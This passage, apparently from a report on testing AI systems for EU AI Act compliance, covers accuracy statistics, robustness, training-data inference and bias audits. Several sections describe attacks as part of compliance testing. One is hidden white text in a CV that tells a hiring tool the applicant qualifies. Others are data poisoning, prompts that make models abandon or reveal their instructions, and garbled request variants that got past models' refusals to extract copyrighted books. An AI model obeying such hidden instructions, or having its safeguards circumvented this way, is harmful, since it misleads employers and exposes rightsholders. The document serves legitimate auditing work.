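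If the system complies with 30 of 200 plainly worded requests, the outcome is clearly reproducible and hard to call unforeseeable. If it complied only once in hundreds of attempts, the evidence would be weaker, because the law does not require safeguards to be perfect. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Comparing several providers' systems would help show what the state of the art is.

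If the system refuses all 300 requests in another test, the result puts an upper limit on its failure rate only for requests like those. It does not confirm compliance, because the safeguards must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The duty also includes correcting reported misuse, which the tester can check by reporting a request that worked and trying it again later. If the request still works a month after the provider received the report, that is evidence that the provider does not correct reported misuse.

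Consent cannot make a test for child sexual abuse material lawful. According to the recitals, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to assess compliance, but only where national law provides a defence. A researcher without such a defence could commit a serious crime by running the test, whatever the motive, and should leave it to authorised bodies. Authorities can also examine how the provider cleaned its training data and what its filters block, without generating any material.

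### A regulator's own tests

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used tests of a chatbot in an enforcement case, though under the GDPR rather than the AI Act. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing press reports and tests of the app. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, did not block users who said they were minors, and gave replies unsuitable for children.

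The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025. Luka had introduced age checks by then, but the authority's technical tests found them still deficient. Anyone could have discovered the original lack of an age check by opening an account, and an endpoint test can prove this sort of fact. The Garante also tested the product that Italians were using, whereas LARA tests models inside workplaces that Aithos built.

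The same decision found, from documents, that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data and that its privacy policy was inadequate. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika, and asked the company for information about its risk assessments and the personal data it had used.

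## Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, combines several duties, some of which do not affect a system's everyday answers.

| Part of Article 15 | What it requires | What queries can do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, paragraphs 1 and 3 | An "appropriate" level, held consistently, with the level and metrics declared in the instructions for use | Refute or confirm the declared figure |
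| Errors and faults, paragraph 4 | A system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Expose badly handled inputs, but very little about internal failures |
| Feedback loops, paragraph 4 | Systems that keep learning must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs | Detect a growing bias after it has appeared |
| Cybersecurity, paragraph 5 | Resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities | Prove a weakness, but not the absence of one |

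### Testing a declared accuracy figure

The hiring tool's scores have no known right answers to test against, but suppose it also reports whether each CV meets the job's minimum requirements, such as a forklift licence and two years' experience. Two people can read the CV and agree on the right answer. The accuracy declared in the instructions for this check is 95%, and the tester finds that the tool gets 930 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases right.

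If the true accuracy is 95%, the result of a 1,000-case test varies by chance with a standard error of:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069

The observed 93% is therefore almost three standard errors too low:

z = (0.93 − 0.95) / 0.0069 ≈ −2.9

A tool that was 95% accurate would do this badly in only about two of every 1,000 such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is about 91.4% to 94.6%, which excludes the declared figure. With only 100 cases, the same shortfall would give a z of −0.9, and the tester could conclude nothing. The tester needs about 820 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a tool whose true accuracy is 93%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

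The tester's labels also have to be right. If 2% of them are wrong, a tool that is truly 95% accurate will appear to be right in 93.2% of cases (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02). Careless labelling could therefore explain nearly the whole shortfall, and the provider's lawyers could reasonably ask who labelled the data.

The test cases must come from the population for which the provider intends the tool. Suppose the tool is 96% accurate on office jobs and 86% accurate on warehouse jobs, and the provider intends it for a mix of nine office applications to one warehouse application. Its overall accuracy is then 95%. A tester whose sample contains 30% warehouse applications will measure 93% and wrongly accuse the provider of a false declaration. The lower accuracy on warehouse jobs is still worth reporting as a separate finding.

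Finally, the tester has to use the declared metric. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that the Act lets the provider choose this metric. A provider can therefore declare a figure that is correct but nearly uninformative. If only 5% of applicants meet a job's requirements, a program that rejects every CV is 95% accurate. A tester who also counts how many qualified applicants the program accepts would find that it accepts none, but the declared figure would still be correct.

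A provider can also protect itself by declaring a lower accuracy. If it had declared 90% in the instructions, the same 930 correct answers would have supported the declaration, and the dispute would instead be about whether 90% is good enough.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires consistent performance over the system's lifetime, so one test is not enough. If a CV-screening tool gets 95% of 1,000 cases right in January and 92% of 1,000 new cases right in July, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 2.7). The tool or the applicants may have changed, which the tester can check by resubmitting January's CVs in July. If the tool still gets 95% of them right, the newer CVs are probably harder. It is unclear whether a drop for that reason breaches the duty, because the Act does not define "consistently".

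### Errors, faults and feedback loops

Resilience to errors is easiest to test with pairs of inputs. For example, a tester submits 500 CVs, each first as a clean file and then as a slightly crooked phone photograph. If the photographs turn 40 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by six percentage points. The test for whether this drop is due to chance uses only the 50 changed answers and gives z = (40 − 10)/√50, or about 4.2.

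The drop is real, but the Act requires a system to be "as resilient as possible", so the tester also needs evidence of how resilient the system could have been. Running the same photographs through competing tools would provide some of that evidence. The sales materials are also relevant, because a provider that invites applicants to photograph their CVs would struggle to argue that photographs are an unusual input.

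An outside tester can't trigger most faults inside a system. The tester can send an empty or corrupted file and see whether the tool returns an error message or scores the file as if it were valid. But an ordinary query can't make the provider's database fail, and overloading a live service with traffic would harm its users and could be illegal. Engineers instead cause faults on purpose in a copy of the production system, a practice called chaos engineering. Buscemi and colleagues include it among their tests for Article 15.

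The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that keep learning after release. Suppose the hiring tool retrains each month on recruiters' decisions. It scores applicants with career breaks slightly too low, so recruiters interview and hire fewer of them. The next month's data then contain fewer successful applicants with career breaks, and the tool lowers their scores further.

An outsider can look for this by submitting the same set of paired CVs every month, each pair identical except for the career break. If the score gap within pairs grows from four points in January to seven in June, that is good evidence of a problem, though an ordinary software update could also have caused it. The provider's retraining records would show which was the cause.

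A stable gap is harder to interpret. The tool may not be learning, in which case the rule doesn't apply. It may be learning under good controls, or it may have no controls and the bias hasn't built up yet. Suppose one provider has a control that stops retraining when the gap reaches ten points, and another doesn't. While the gap stays at four points, their tools can give identical answers every month. A tester can't confirm from the endpoint that the control exists until something triggers it, and even then may see only that the scores stopped changing.

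### Why attack tests work in one direction

Article 15(5) names several kinds of attack. Data poisoning tampers with the training data before release, and model poisoning tampers with pre-trained components used in training. Other attacks target the finished system, using inputs designed to cause a mistake or trying to extract confidential information. A tester can try these by querying the system.

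Suppose a tester takes a CV that lacks the required forklift licence and adds white text on the white page telling the tool that the applicant meets every requirement. If the tool's answer changes from "no" to "yes", the tester has proved that an outsider can alter its output. Repeating the attack would show how reliably it works, but later failures would not undo the finding.

Proving that a system has a weakness does not necessarily prove a breach. The Act requires security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that nobody can guarantee complete protection against attack. A trick that any applicant could copy from a website is strong evidence that the provider did too little, but an attack that took three specialists a month is much weaker evidence, at least for a hiring tool.

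When an attack fails, the tester learns only that this attacker did not succeed with these methods and this budget. A simple model shows how much the budget matters. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)ᵏ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

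A tester who stops after 100 attempts will miss this weakness 61% of the time. Real attempts can also be spread across many people. If 1,000 applicants each try the trick once, about five will get through.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A thousand variants of one hidden sentence may all fail for the same reason, in which case the tester learns little more from them than from the first ten. An attacker who studies each failure and adjusts the next attempt may succeed far sooner than the formula predicts. The 3/n bound does not cover inputs that an attacker seeks out, and a planted backdoor can defeat any efficient search. Someone with access to the model's internals also has stronger methods than someone who can only query it. A report of a failed attack is therefore of little use unless it gives the methods, the number of attempts, the time spent and the attacker's access.

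The Act also mentions measures to detect and respond to attacks, and the tester may see evidence of these. If the provider suspends the test account after 40 hidden instructions, some kind of detection is probably working, although a crude traffic limit could have the same effect. If nothing happens after 2,000 blatant attempts, that is only weak evidence against the provider, since its security staff may be watching without intervening.

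### COMPL-AI and its benchmarks

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to turn the AI Act into a set of model tests. It derives 18 technical requirements for large language models from the Act and links 12 of them to benchmarks. The robustness tests present multiple-choice questions with spelling errors, in dialect or reworded, and measure how much the model's performance changes. The cyberattack resilience tests use published attack prompts designed to make the model abandon or reveal its instructions.

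The other six requirements have no benchmark scores of their own:

| Requirement | Why it has no benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) | No clear technical definition or benchmark; depends heavily on the system around the model |
| Explainability | No adequate tool for explaining a language model's output or measuring how well it has been explained |
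| Summary of risks | Compiles results from the other tests; a full assessment also depends on the use |
| Summary of evaluations | Compiles results from the other tests |
| General description | A document, for which the provider fills in a form |
| Environmental impact | Calculated from the provider's figures on training hardware, power and time |

The count of 12 overstates what someone outside the company can test. Guldimann and colleagues could not score the suitability of training data because they had no access to the models' data. Every model scored a perfect 1 on privacy, which they attribute to benchmarks that could not detect memorised personal data in any of them, so a provider could not cite this score as proof of good privacy protection. Every model scored 0 on traceability because none had a built-in watermark. The first results could therefore distinguish one model from another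 on only nine requirements.

Those results cover 12 models from 2024 and earlier and are now of historical interest. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. Scores for technical robustness and safety varied more, from 0.40 for Mistral-7B to 0.83 for GPT-4 Turbo. Some scores for the closed models were incomplete or came from their developers' own reports. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, a news summary of the work, notes that the separate reports on each model gave different overall scores, including 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo. It also notes that the researchers proposed no thresholds for compliance, so neither set of scores could show whether a model complied.

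The project has since rebuilt its software. Its code repository, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), describes an update still in progress, with harder benchmarks to keep up with newer models. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even for benchmarks with the same name. The repository lists benchmarks for eight of the original 12 requirements and for a new one, societal alignment. The other four, training data, copyright, privacy and traceability, are not listed. The maintainers also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models. That may require new tests, because established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks that the new rules address (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025, *Bench-2-CoP*).

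COMPL-AI tests a language model separately from the product built on it. If the hiring tool's provider strips hidden text from CVs before the model reads them, the tool may resist an attack that succeeds against the model. The tool can also fail when the model is secure, if the software around the model corrupts its answers. For Article 15, the tool's own endpoint is therefore the better place to test.

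These scores can mislead. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that helps BNP Paribas staff review language models against COMPL-AI's requirements. In a trial with four small open models, all four scored 1.000 for robustness. The setup did not expose the token probabilities that the proper test needs, so a simpler substitute ran. All four also had the same privacy score, 0.728, because that check scanned a set of invented bank documents and never queried the models. The paper discloses both facts, and the dashboard marks the substitute test, but the robustness score counts for a fifth of the headline "Trust Factor". Leaving it out and reweighting the rest would lower Llama 3.1 8B's Trust Factor from 66.4 to about 58 out of 100.

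### Testing for an "appropriate" level without a threshold

The dashboard colours a result green at 0.70 or above, and all four models scored below that. Quériaux and colleagues say this threshold is a policy choice and does not come from the Act. If the bank had set it at 0.65, three of the four models would have been green with the same answers.

The Act gives no number. It tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and leaves the detail to standards that are still unfinished. The German standards body, DIN, lists a project called *AI trustworthiness framework*, which covers a joint draft on accuracy and robustness. It also lists separate standards on accuracy and on robustness, both begun on 4 August 2026. Work on cybersecurity is further along. CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) went to national standards bodies for comment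 in May. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal.

The finished standards probably won't contain a pass mark for hiring tools. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector", and a single percentage is unlikely to suit both a CV checker and a system that controls a power grid. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) studied regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision. They write in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* that nobody can prescribe metrics, thresholds and testing methods in advance, because each case involves a different system, sector and level of risk. A standard may therefore set out how providers should choose and justify their own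 thresholds.

Queries can still settle some cases. If only 5% of applicants meet the requirements and the tool is 90% accurate, it makes twice as many mistakes as a program that always answers "no". The tool may still be useful, since it could find nearly all the qualified applicants, but a provider that chose accuracy as its metric would need to explain the result. A tester can also compare the tool with its competitors, or with the recruiters who did the same work before. An accuracy of 93% looks hard to defend if every competing tool reaches 98% on the same CVs, but much better if recruiters working alone get 88% right.

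These comparisons inform an authority's judgment, which also depends on the consequences of mistakes. An applicant who is wrongly rejected may miss out on a job if the rejection automatically ends the application, but is only inconvenienced if a recruiter corrects it within the hour. The tester can count the mistakes but will need the employer's records to find out what happened after each one.

The statistics are simple once someone sets a threshold. If a standard or contract required at least 90% accuracy, the 930 correct answers out of 1,000 that refuted a declaration of 95% would put the tool about 3.2 standard errors above the threshold, which is good evidence that it passes. Much of what an endpoint test can't decide about "appropriate" accuracy is therefore undecidable because the rules don't set a threshold, and more queries won't change that.

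### Safeguards that do not change the answers

Even with a complete set of thresholds, querying a system could not verify some other parts of Article 15. A provider that checks its training files for tampering and finds none will train on the same files it would have used without checking. If an attacker had poisoned the data, a tester might notice the effect, such as a high score for every CV that mentions a particular college. But the absence of such an effect is little evidence that anyone checked. An inspector would want to see where each file came from, who could change it and what the checks recorded.

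Querying the hiring tool cannot show whether its weights are stored securely, because the tool gives the same answers after a thief copies the weights. The thief can study the copy for ways to attack the tool. Evidence about storage has to come from access controls, server logs and tests of the provider's network.

Backup plans take effect only when something breaks. The Act says that robustness "may" be achieved through backup or fail-safe plans, so a provider can choose other technical solutions, but a provider that claims to have a backup should be able to prove it. An outsider could query the tool every five minutes for a year. If it stopped responding for six hours, the backup probably failed, unless the plan was to shut down safely and hand the work to recruiters. If it responded all year, the backup may have worked, or nothing may have gone wrong. Records of a drill in which engineers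 switched off the main server would be much better evidence.

Security standards for AI tend to concern this kind of practice. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that a standard published in January 2026 by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, sets 13 principles covering a system's life from secure design onward. Following it may well make a system safer, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act and gives no presumption of conformity.

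A provider's documents can be complete even if its system performs poorly. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has documented error rates and completed its robustness test reports. A provider could answer "yes" to both and still sell a tool that misreads photographed CVs. An authority that holds the robustness report can submit, say, twenty of its test cases to the live endpoint and compare the results with those reported.

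## Training data and data governance

Article 10 of the AI Act mostly requires providers to do work on data before release, and that work may not be detectable from the system's outputs.

### What the Act requires

The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, lists the required practices in paragraph 2. For the hiring tool, they would include:

- **Design choices (a):** for example, whether the tool learns from recruiters' past decisions or from how well new employees later did.
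- **Collection and origin (b):** where the old applications came from and, because they are personal data, why employers first collected them.
- **Preparation (c):** how staff labelled, cleaned and combined the records.
- **Assumptions (d):** what the data are supposed to measure, such as whether "hired in 2019" means "suitable".
- **Suitability (e):** whether the provider has enough usable applications of the right kind.
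- **Bias (f and g):** an examination for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and appropriate measures against them.
- **Gaps (h):** which shortcomings in the data would prevent compliance, and how to deal with them.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 10 require the datasets themselves to be relevant, representative, as complete and free of errors as possible, and suited to the place and setting of use. Applications for office jobs in Dublin, for example, may be a poor basis for scoring warehouse workers in Gdańsk. If the provider wrote the scoring rules by hand and trained no model, Article 10 applies only to the testing data. A tester who sees only scores may not know whether they come from a trained model or handwritten rules.

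The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out two further data duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The exemption for openly licensed models covers neither duty.

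An outsider can try to infer facts about training data in three ways. *Extraction* gets a model to reproduce text it has memorised. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular item was in the training set, and *property inference* estimates what share of the data had some trait.

### Extraction of memorised text

A long passage that a model reproduces word for word is the most convincing evidence of the three. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to obtain such passages from four commercial models through interfaces that returned only text (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the first words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If the reply reproduced at least 60% of the rest of the opening in one unbroken run, they kept asking for more, then compared the result with the book, counting only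 long, nearly verbatim passages.

Two of the models complied immediately. To get past the other two models' safeguards, the researchers sent many garbled variants of the instruction, with letters replaced by digits or words out of order. The table gives the results of one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Variants sent to get past safeguards | Share of the book recovered |
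|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. It also shows an unusually favourable case, since Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright and most experiments recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, and experiments on newer ones might recover more or less.

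Chance can't plausibly explain a recovered chapter. Even if each of the next 50 words in a novel had only two equally plausible options, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, about a million billion, and a model that had never seen the text would almost never pick the right one. But the recovered chapter doesn't show how the text got into the training data. The provider may have bought the book, downloaded a pirated copy or collected web pages that quoted it at length.

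Failure to extract a text is weak evidence that the provider didn't train on it. Models memorise only part of their training data, and filters can block them from reproducing that part. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so we don't know how much more it had memorised. Extraction also doesn't work on the hiring tool, because it returns only a number and two sentences.

### Membership inference

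Membership inference can show whether a given record was in a model's training set, without the model having to reproduce anything. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this on classifiers trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, with records such as those in a hospital discharge dataset.

The method relies on models usually being more confident about examples they trained on. For a language model, the basic test statistic is the average loss per token:

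ℓ(x) = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is a text of n tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token based on the ones before it. The loss would be about 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and about 2.3 if every token had a probability of 0.1. The simplest test classifies x as part of the training set if its loss is below some threshold.

But a cliché also has a low loss, whether or not the model trained on that copy of it. Stronger tests therefore compare the model with a reference model that did not train on x, for example by taking the difference:

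T(x) = ℓ(x) under the reference model − ℓ(x) under the tested model

A large T suggests that the tested model learned something from x itself. Both statistics need token probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) instead estimates word probabilities from the continuations a model writes. On open models, its method matched or beat many methods that use the real probabilities.

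Researchers usually measure success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training item gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen item outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. They matched the training and non-training texts for wording and, where they could, for quality and date. The best methods, including one of the simplest, averaged 0.68. When the texts were no longer matched, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, so a test can appear to detect training when it is detecting a difference in style. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) also reports AUCs below 0.7, using thousands of smaller models trained as references.

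Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closest to an ideal experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model with the same data in the same order, but replaced a small part of it with 7,814 documents they chose. Each document had a partner of similar length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went in. They used the developer's original run, which lacked the insertions, as the reference.

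Even with this reference, which no outsider would have, the AUC for documents seen once was 0.767. At a threshold that would wrongly flag only 1% of unseen documents, the test identified 3.8% of those the model had seen. A refined statistic identified 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each kind of source.

Suppose a rightsholder tests 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training set. A test with a 3.8% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag about four of the 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so roughly 96% of the flagged documents would not have been in the training set.

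The test works much better when the model has seen a document repeatedly or when many documents are tested together. It caught most scientific papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Pooling evidence across documents worked even better. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the model. A newspaper with a large archive is therefore much better placed than the author of a single essay, but it still needs comparable articles that the model certainly never saw and a reference model close to the one it is testing.

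### Why a membership score is not proof

A publisher who accuses a provider has to show that the score would be rare if the provider had not used the article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for a commercial model nobody can show this. The quantity the publisher needs is the false-positive rate:

FPR = P(T(f, x) falls in S | f trained without x)

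S is the range of scores that count as a positive result, and the probability is taken over all the models f that the training process might have produced without the article. Measuring this probability would require retraining the model many times without the article. The publisher has one finished model, doesn't know what other data went into it or how the provider trained it, and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

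Researchers have tried to estimate the rate with fewer resources, for example by scoring articles published after the provider stopped collecting data, which the model can't have seen. But newer articles mention newer events, and the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. A similar problem affects audio. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that membership inference reached an apparent AUC of 93.8% on the LibriSpeech speech dataset. A classifier that never used the model reached 99.8% from the sound of the recordings, so the high score was not evidence of memorisation.

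Another idea is to compare the published article with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the internet. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model trained on reviews and encyclopedia entries, but not on the books, would still assign a much higher probability to the Harry Potter version than to the Leo Osborne one.

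Banaei and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. After the insertions, scientific papers that the model had never seen became more predictable by 0.042 units of log-probability per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. Including a particular paper in the training data added only a further 0.023 for that paper. Without the matched partners, an auditor could easily have mistaken the general improvement for evidence that the model had trained on individual papers.

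Zhang and colleagues' argument is about proof, so a high membership score may still give an authority enough reason to ask which datasets the provider used.

### Planted strings

A publisher who plans ahead can get a sound false-positive rate without retraining a model. For example, it can generate 1,000 random strings, hide one chosen at random in the code of a web page, and keep the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the publisher computes the model's loss on all 1,000.

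If the model never trained on the published string, it has no reason to favour that string over the others. Each of the 1,000 was equally likely to be the one on the page, so the published string will rank first by chance one time in 1,000. More generally, if there are N strings, the chance that the published one ranks among the top k is at most:

FPR ≤ k/N

The calculation is valid for any model because the randomness comes from the publisher's own draw, not from the training process. It requires that the published string had no other influence on the model, so the string should be meaningless and hidden from readers, who might otherwise discuss it elsewhere.

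Publishers also have to report the strings that didn't rank first, because a publisher that plants strings in 50 pages, each with its own set of 999 alternatives, has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) that at least one ranks first by luck. A low rank proves very little. The crawler may have missed the page, the provider's cleaning software may have deleted the string, or the model may have trained on it once without memorizing it.

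Watermarked text works on a similar principle. Zhang and colleagues report that tests can detect training on it even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. Neither method helps with articles already online without a string or watermark. Cryptographic proofs of training data could cover those articles too, but only if the provider cooperates.

### Copyright policies and training summaries

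Planted strings can expose lapses in a provider's copyright policy. Suppose a news site opts out of data mining in January and plants a string in its new pages in February. If a model trained that summer ranks the string first, the text almost certainly reached the training data despite the opt-out. The provider's crawler may have ignored the opt-out, or another website may have copied the page without including the opt-out.

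Article 53 requires a policy, but a provider with a careful policy could still make this mistake, and one without a policy might avoid it only because it never visited the site. To check whether a provider has a policy, an official needs the policy document, the crawler's settings and the instructions to the staff who run the crawler.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively for training summaries and found five published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The AI Office could not enforce the duty to publish a summary until August 2026, and providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, a missing summary is a breach only for newer models, so the tester has to know the model's release date.

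The official template has sections on the provider and model, the data sources, and the handling of opt-outs and illegal content. The sources include public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 checks of qualities such as clarity, completeness and correctness. A reader can judge clarity from the text, but needs other evidence to judge correctness.

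Extracting training data from a model can sometimes provide evidence that the provider's published summary of that data is wrong. If the summary mentions no books published after 1925 and the model recites a novel from 2015, the summary looks wrong. But the EU AI Act's recitals call for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed, so leaving out one title is probably not a breach. Extraction also cannot show that the list of sources is complete.

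### Property inference

Representativeness under Article 10(3) depends on the make-up of a whole dataset, so a tester would use property inference to assess it. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) explains that property inference originally meant trying to work out which of two candidate descriptions of the training data fits the model.

*Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes a version that needs only queries. For the hiring tool, it would work roughly as follows. The tester trains 100 imitation tools on data in which 30% of applications came from women, and another 100 on data in which 50% did. The tester then sends the same CVs to all 200 and trains a classifier to recognise from the scores alone which group an imitation belongs to. Finally, the tester runs the classifier on the real tool's scores for those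 CVs.

The result depends on how closely the imitations match the tool, so the tester needs similar applications and a good guess at how the provider trained it. The tester can also generate many texts from a language model further trained on a specialised dataset and count how often the trait appears. Extracted text is a poor sample for this count because the passages a model memorises are usually unlike the rest of its training data. Alignment training, which shapes how a model responds to people, can protect against property inference, according to *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026).

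Even a correct estimate might not settle the legal question. A dataset with 30% women could be representative for a job where 30% of applicants are women. A provider could also have counted each woman's application 2.33 times during training to balance the two groups. The tool might then give the same scores as one trained on equal numbers, in which case the classifier would estimate 50% women for a dataset that contains 30%.

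### Biased scores and unexamined data

It is much easier to submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, which is called a *matched-pair test*. Any consistent difference in scores within the pairs must then come from the name. New York City's bias audits instead compare selection rates among real applicants, whose qualifications may differ.

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of CVs and the employer's cut-off is 60. In 70 pairs only the man's CV passes, and in 30 only the woman's does. Men's CVs therefore pass four percentage points more often, and the difference is too large to be due to chance (z = (70 − 30)/√100 = 4).

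Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran name-swapping tests on commercial and open language models acting as CV screeners. With simple prompts, an instruction to avoid discrimination removed the bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found the opposite in three models that rank CVs by similarity to a job description. Those models significantly favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of tests, and names associated with women in only 11.1%.

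In the first study, switching from the simple prompt to the realistic one would have changed a tester's verdict on the same model from fair to biased. This matters for Article 10 because the training data were the same under both prompts, as was any work the developer had done to examine them.

The hiring tool can also produce a fair result by deleting names before scoring. Every pair then gets identical scores, even if nobody examined the training data. The tool might still have learned to mark down career breaks, which more women than men have, and a test that changes only names would miss this.

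A tool can give unfair results even if its provider examined the data carefully. The provider of the tool with the four-point gap may have found a ten-point gap in an early version, collected more applications from women and recorded the improvement. It would then have examined its data as clause (f) requires. One could still dispute whether its corrections were "appropriate" under clause (g), and the remaining four-point gap is evidence on that question.

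### Datasets, lineage records and interviews

A *lineage record* shows where each file came from and how staff changed it. Buscemi and colleagues list lineage tracking and dataset versioning among their controls, and treat bias in data and fairness in algorithms as separate checks. The table shows what an inspector would need for each clause.

| Clause | Main evidence needed | What queries can add |
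|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) and (d), design choices and assumptions | Design documents and interviews with those who made the choices | Hints from odd scores |
| 10(2)(b), origin | Lineage records and contracts with data suppliers | For language models, extracted text or planted strings |
| 10(2)(c), preparation | Lineage records, labelling instructions and earlier versions of the dataset | Very little |
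| 10(2)(e) and (h), suitability and gaps | Dated assessments, interviews and the datasets | Poor results for one group of applicants |
| 10(2)(f), examination for bias | Dated analyses, the code behind them and interviews | Suspicion only |
| 10(2)(g), measures against bias | Datasets before and after correction, with test results | Matched-pair results |
| 10(3) and (4), quality and fit | The datasets, and information about the intended applicants | A rough estimate of some shares |
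| 53(1)(c), copyright policy | The policy, crawler settings and logs | Proof of some lapses |
| 53(1)(d), training summary | The published summary and an internal list of sources | Some omissions |

Interviews matter most where a document would be easy to write after the fact. An inspector who doubts a bias report can ask the analyst to rerun the analysis on the stored version of the dataset, then check whether the figures match those in the report.

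A new Article 4a, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's copy of the EU AI Act, lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate, and they must delete the sensitive data when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An inspector who arrives two years later may therefore be unable to examine the data and have to rely on the processing records, which must explain why the provider needed it.

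Sometimes the provider never had the training data. In a blog post written before the Act entered into force, Marino pointed out that companies increasingly build on closed models and may be unable to verify what their suppliers say about the training data. If the hiring tool runs on such a model, its provider can show an inspector the job applications it added, but questions about the rest of the training data have to go to the model's developer.

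## Logging and record-keeping

Logs build up as people use a system, whereas most evidence about training data dates from before its release. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. These are events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

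The Act doesn't list the fields a hiring tool's log must contain, or state that every score needs an entry. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a police watchlist. Logs for these systems must at least be able to record:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
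- the reference database the system checked
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Article 12 requires only that a system be able to record events. Article 19 requires providers to keep the resulting logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers in nearly the same words (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Each must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the hiring tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider will usually hold the record of each CV and score. The employer will hold whatever its own recruitment software recorded, such as invitations to interview.

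### What the endpoint shows about logging

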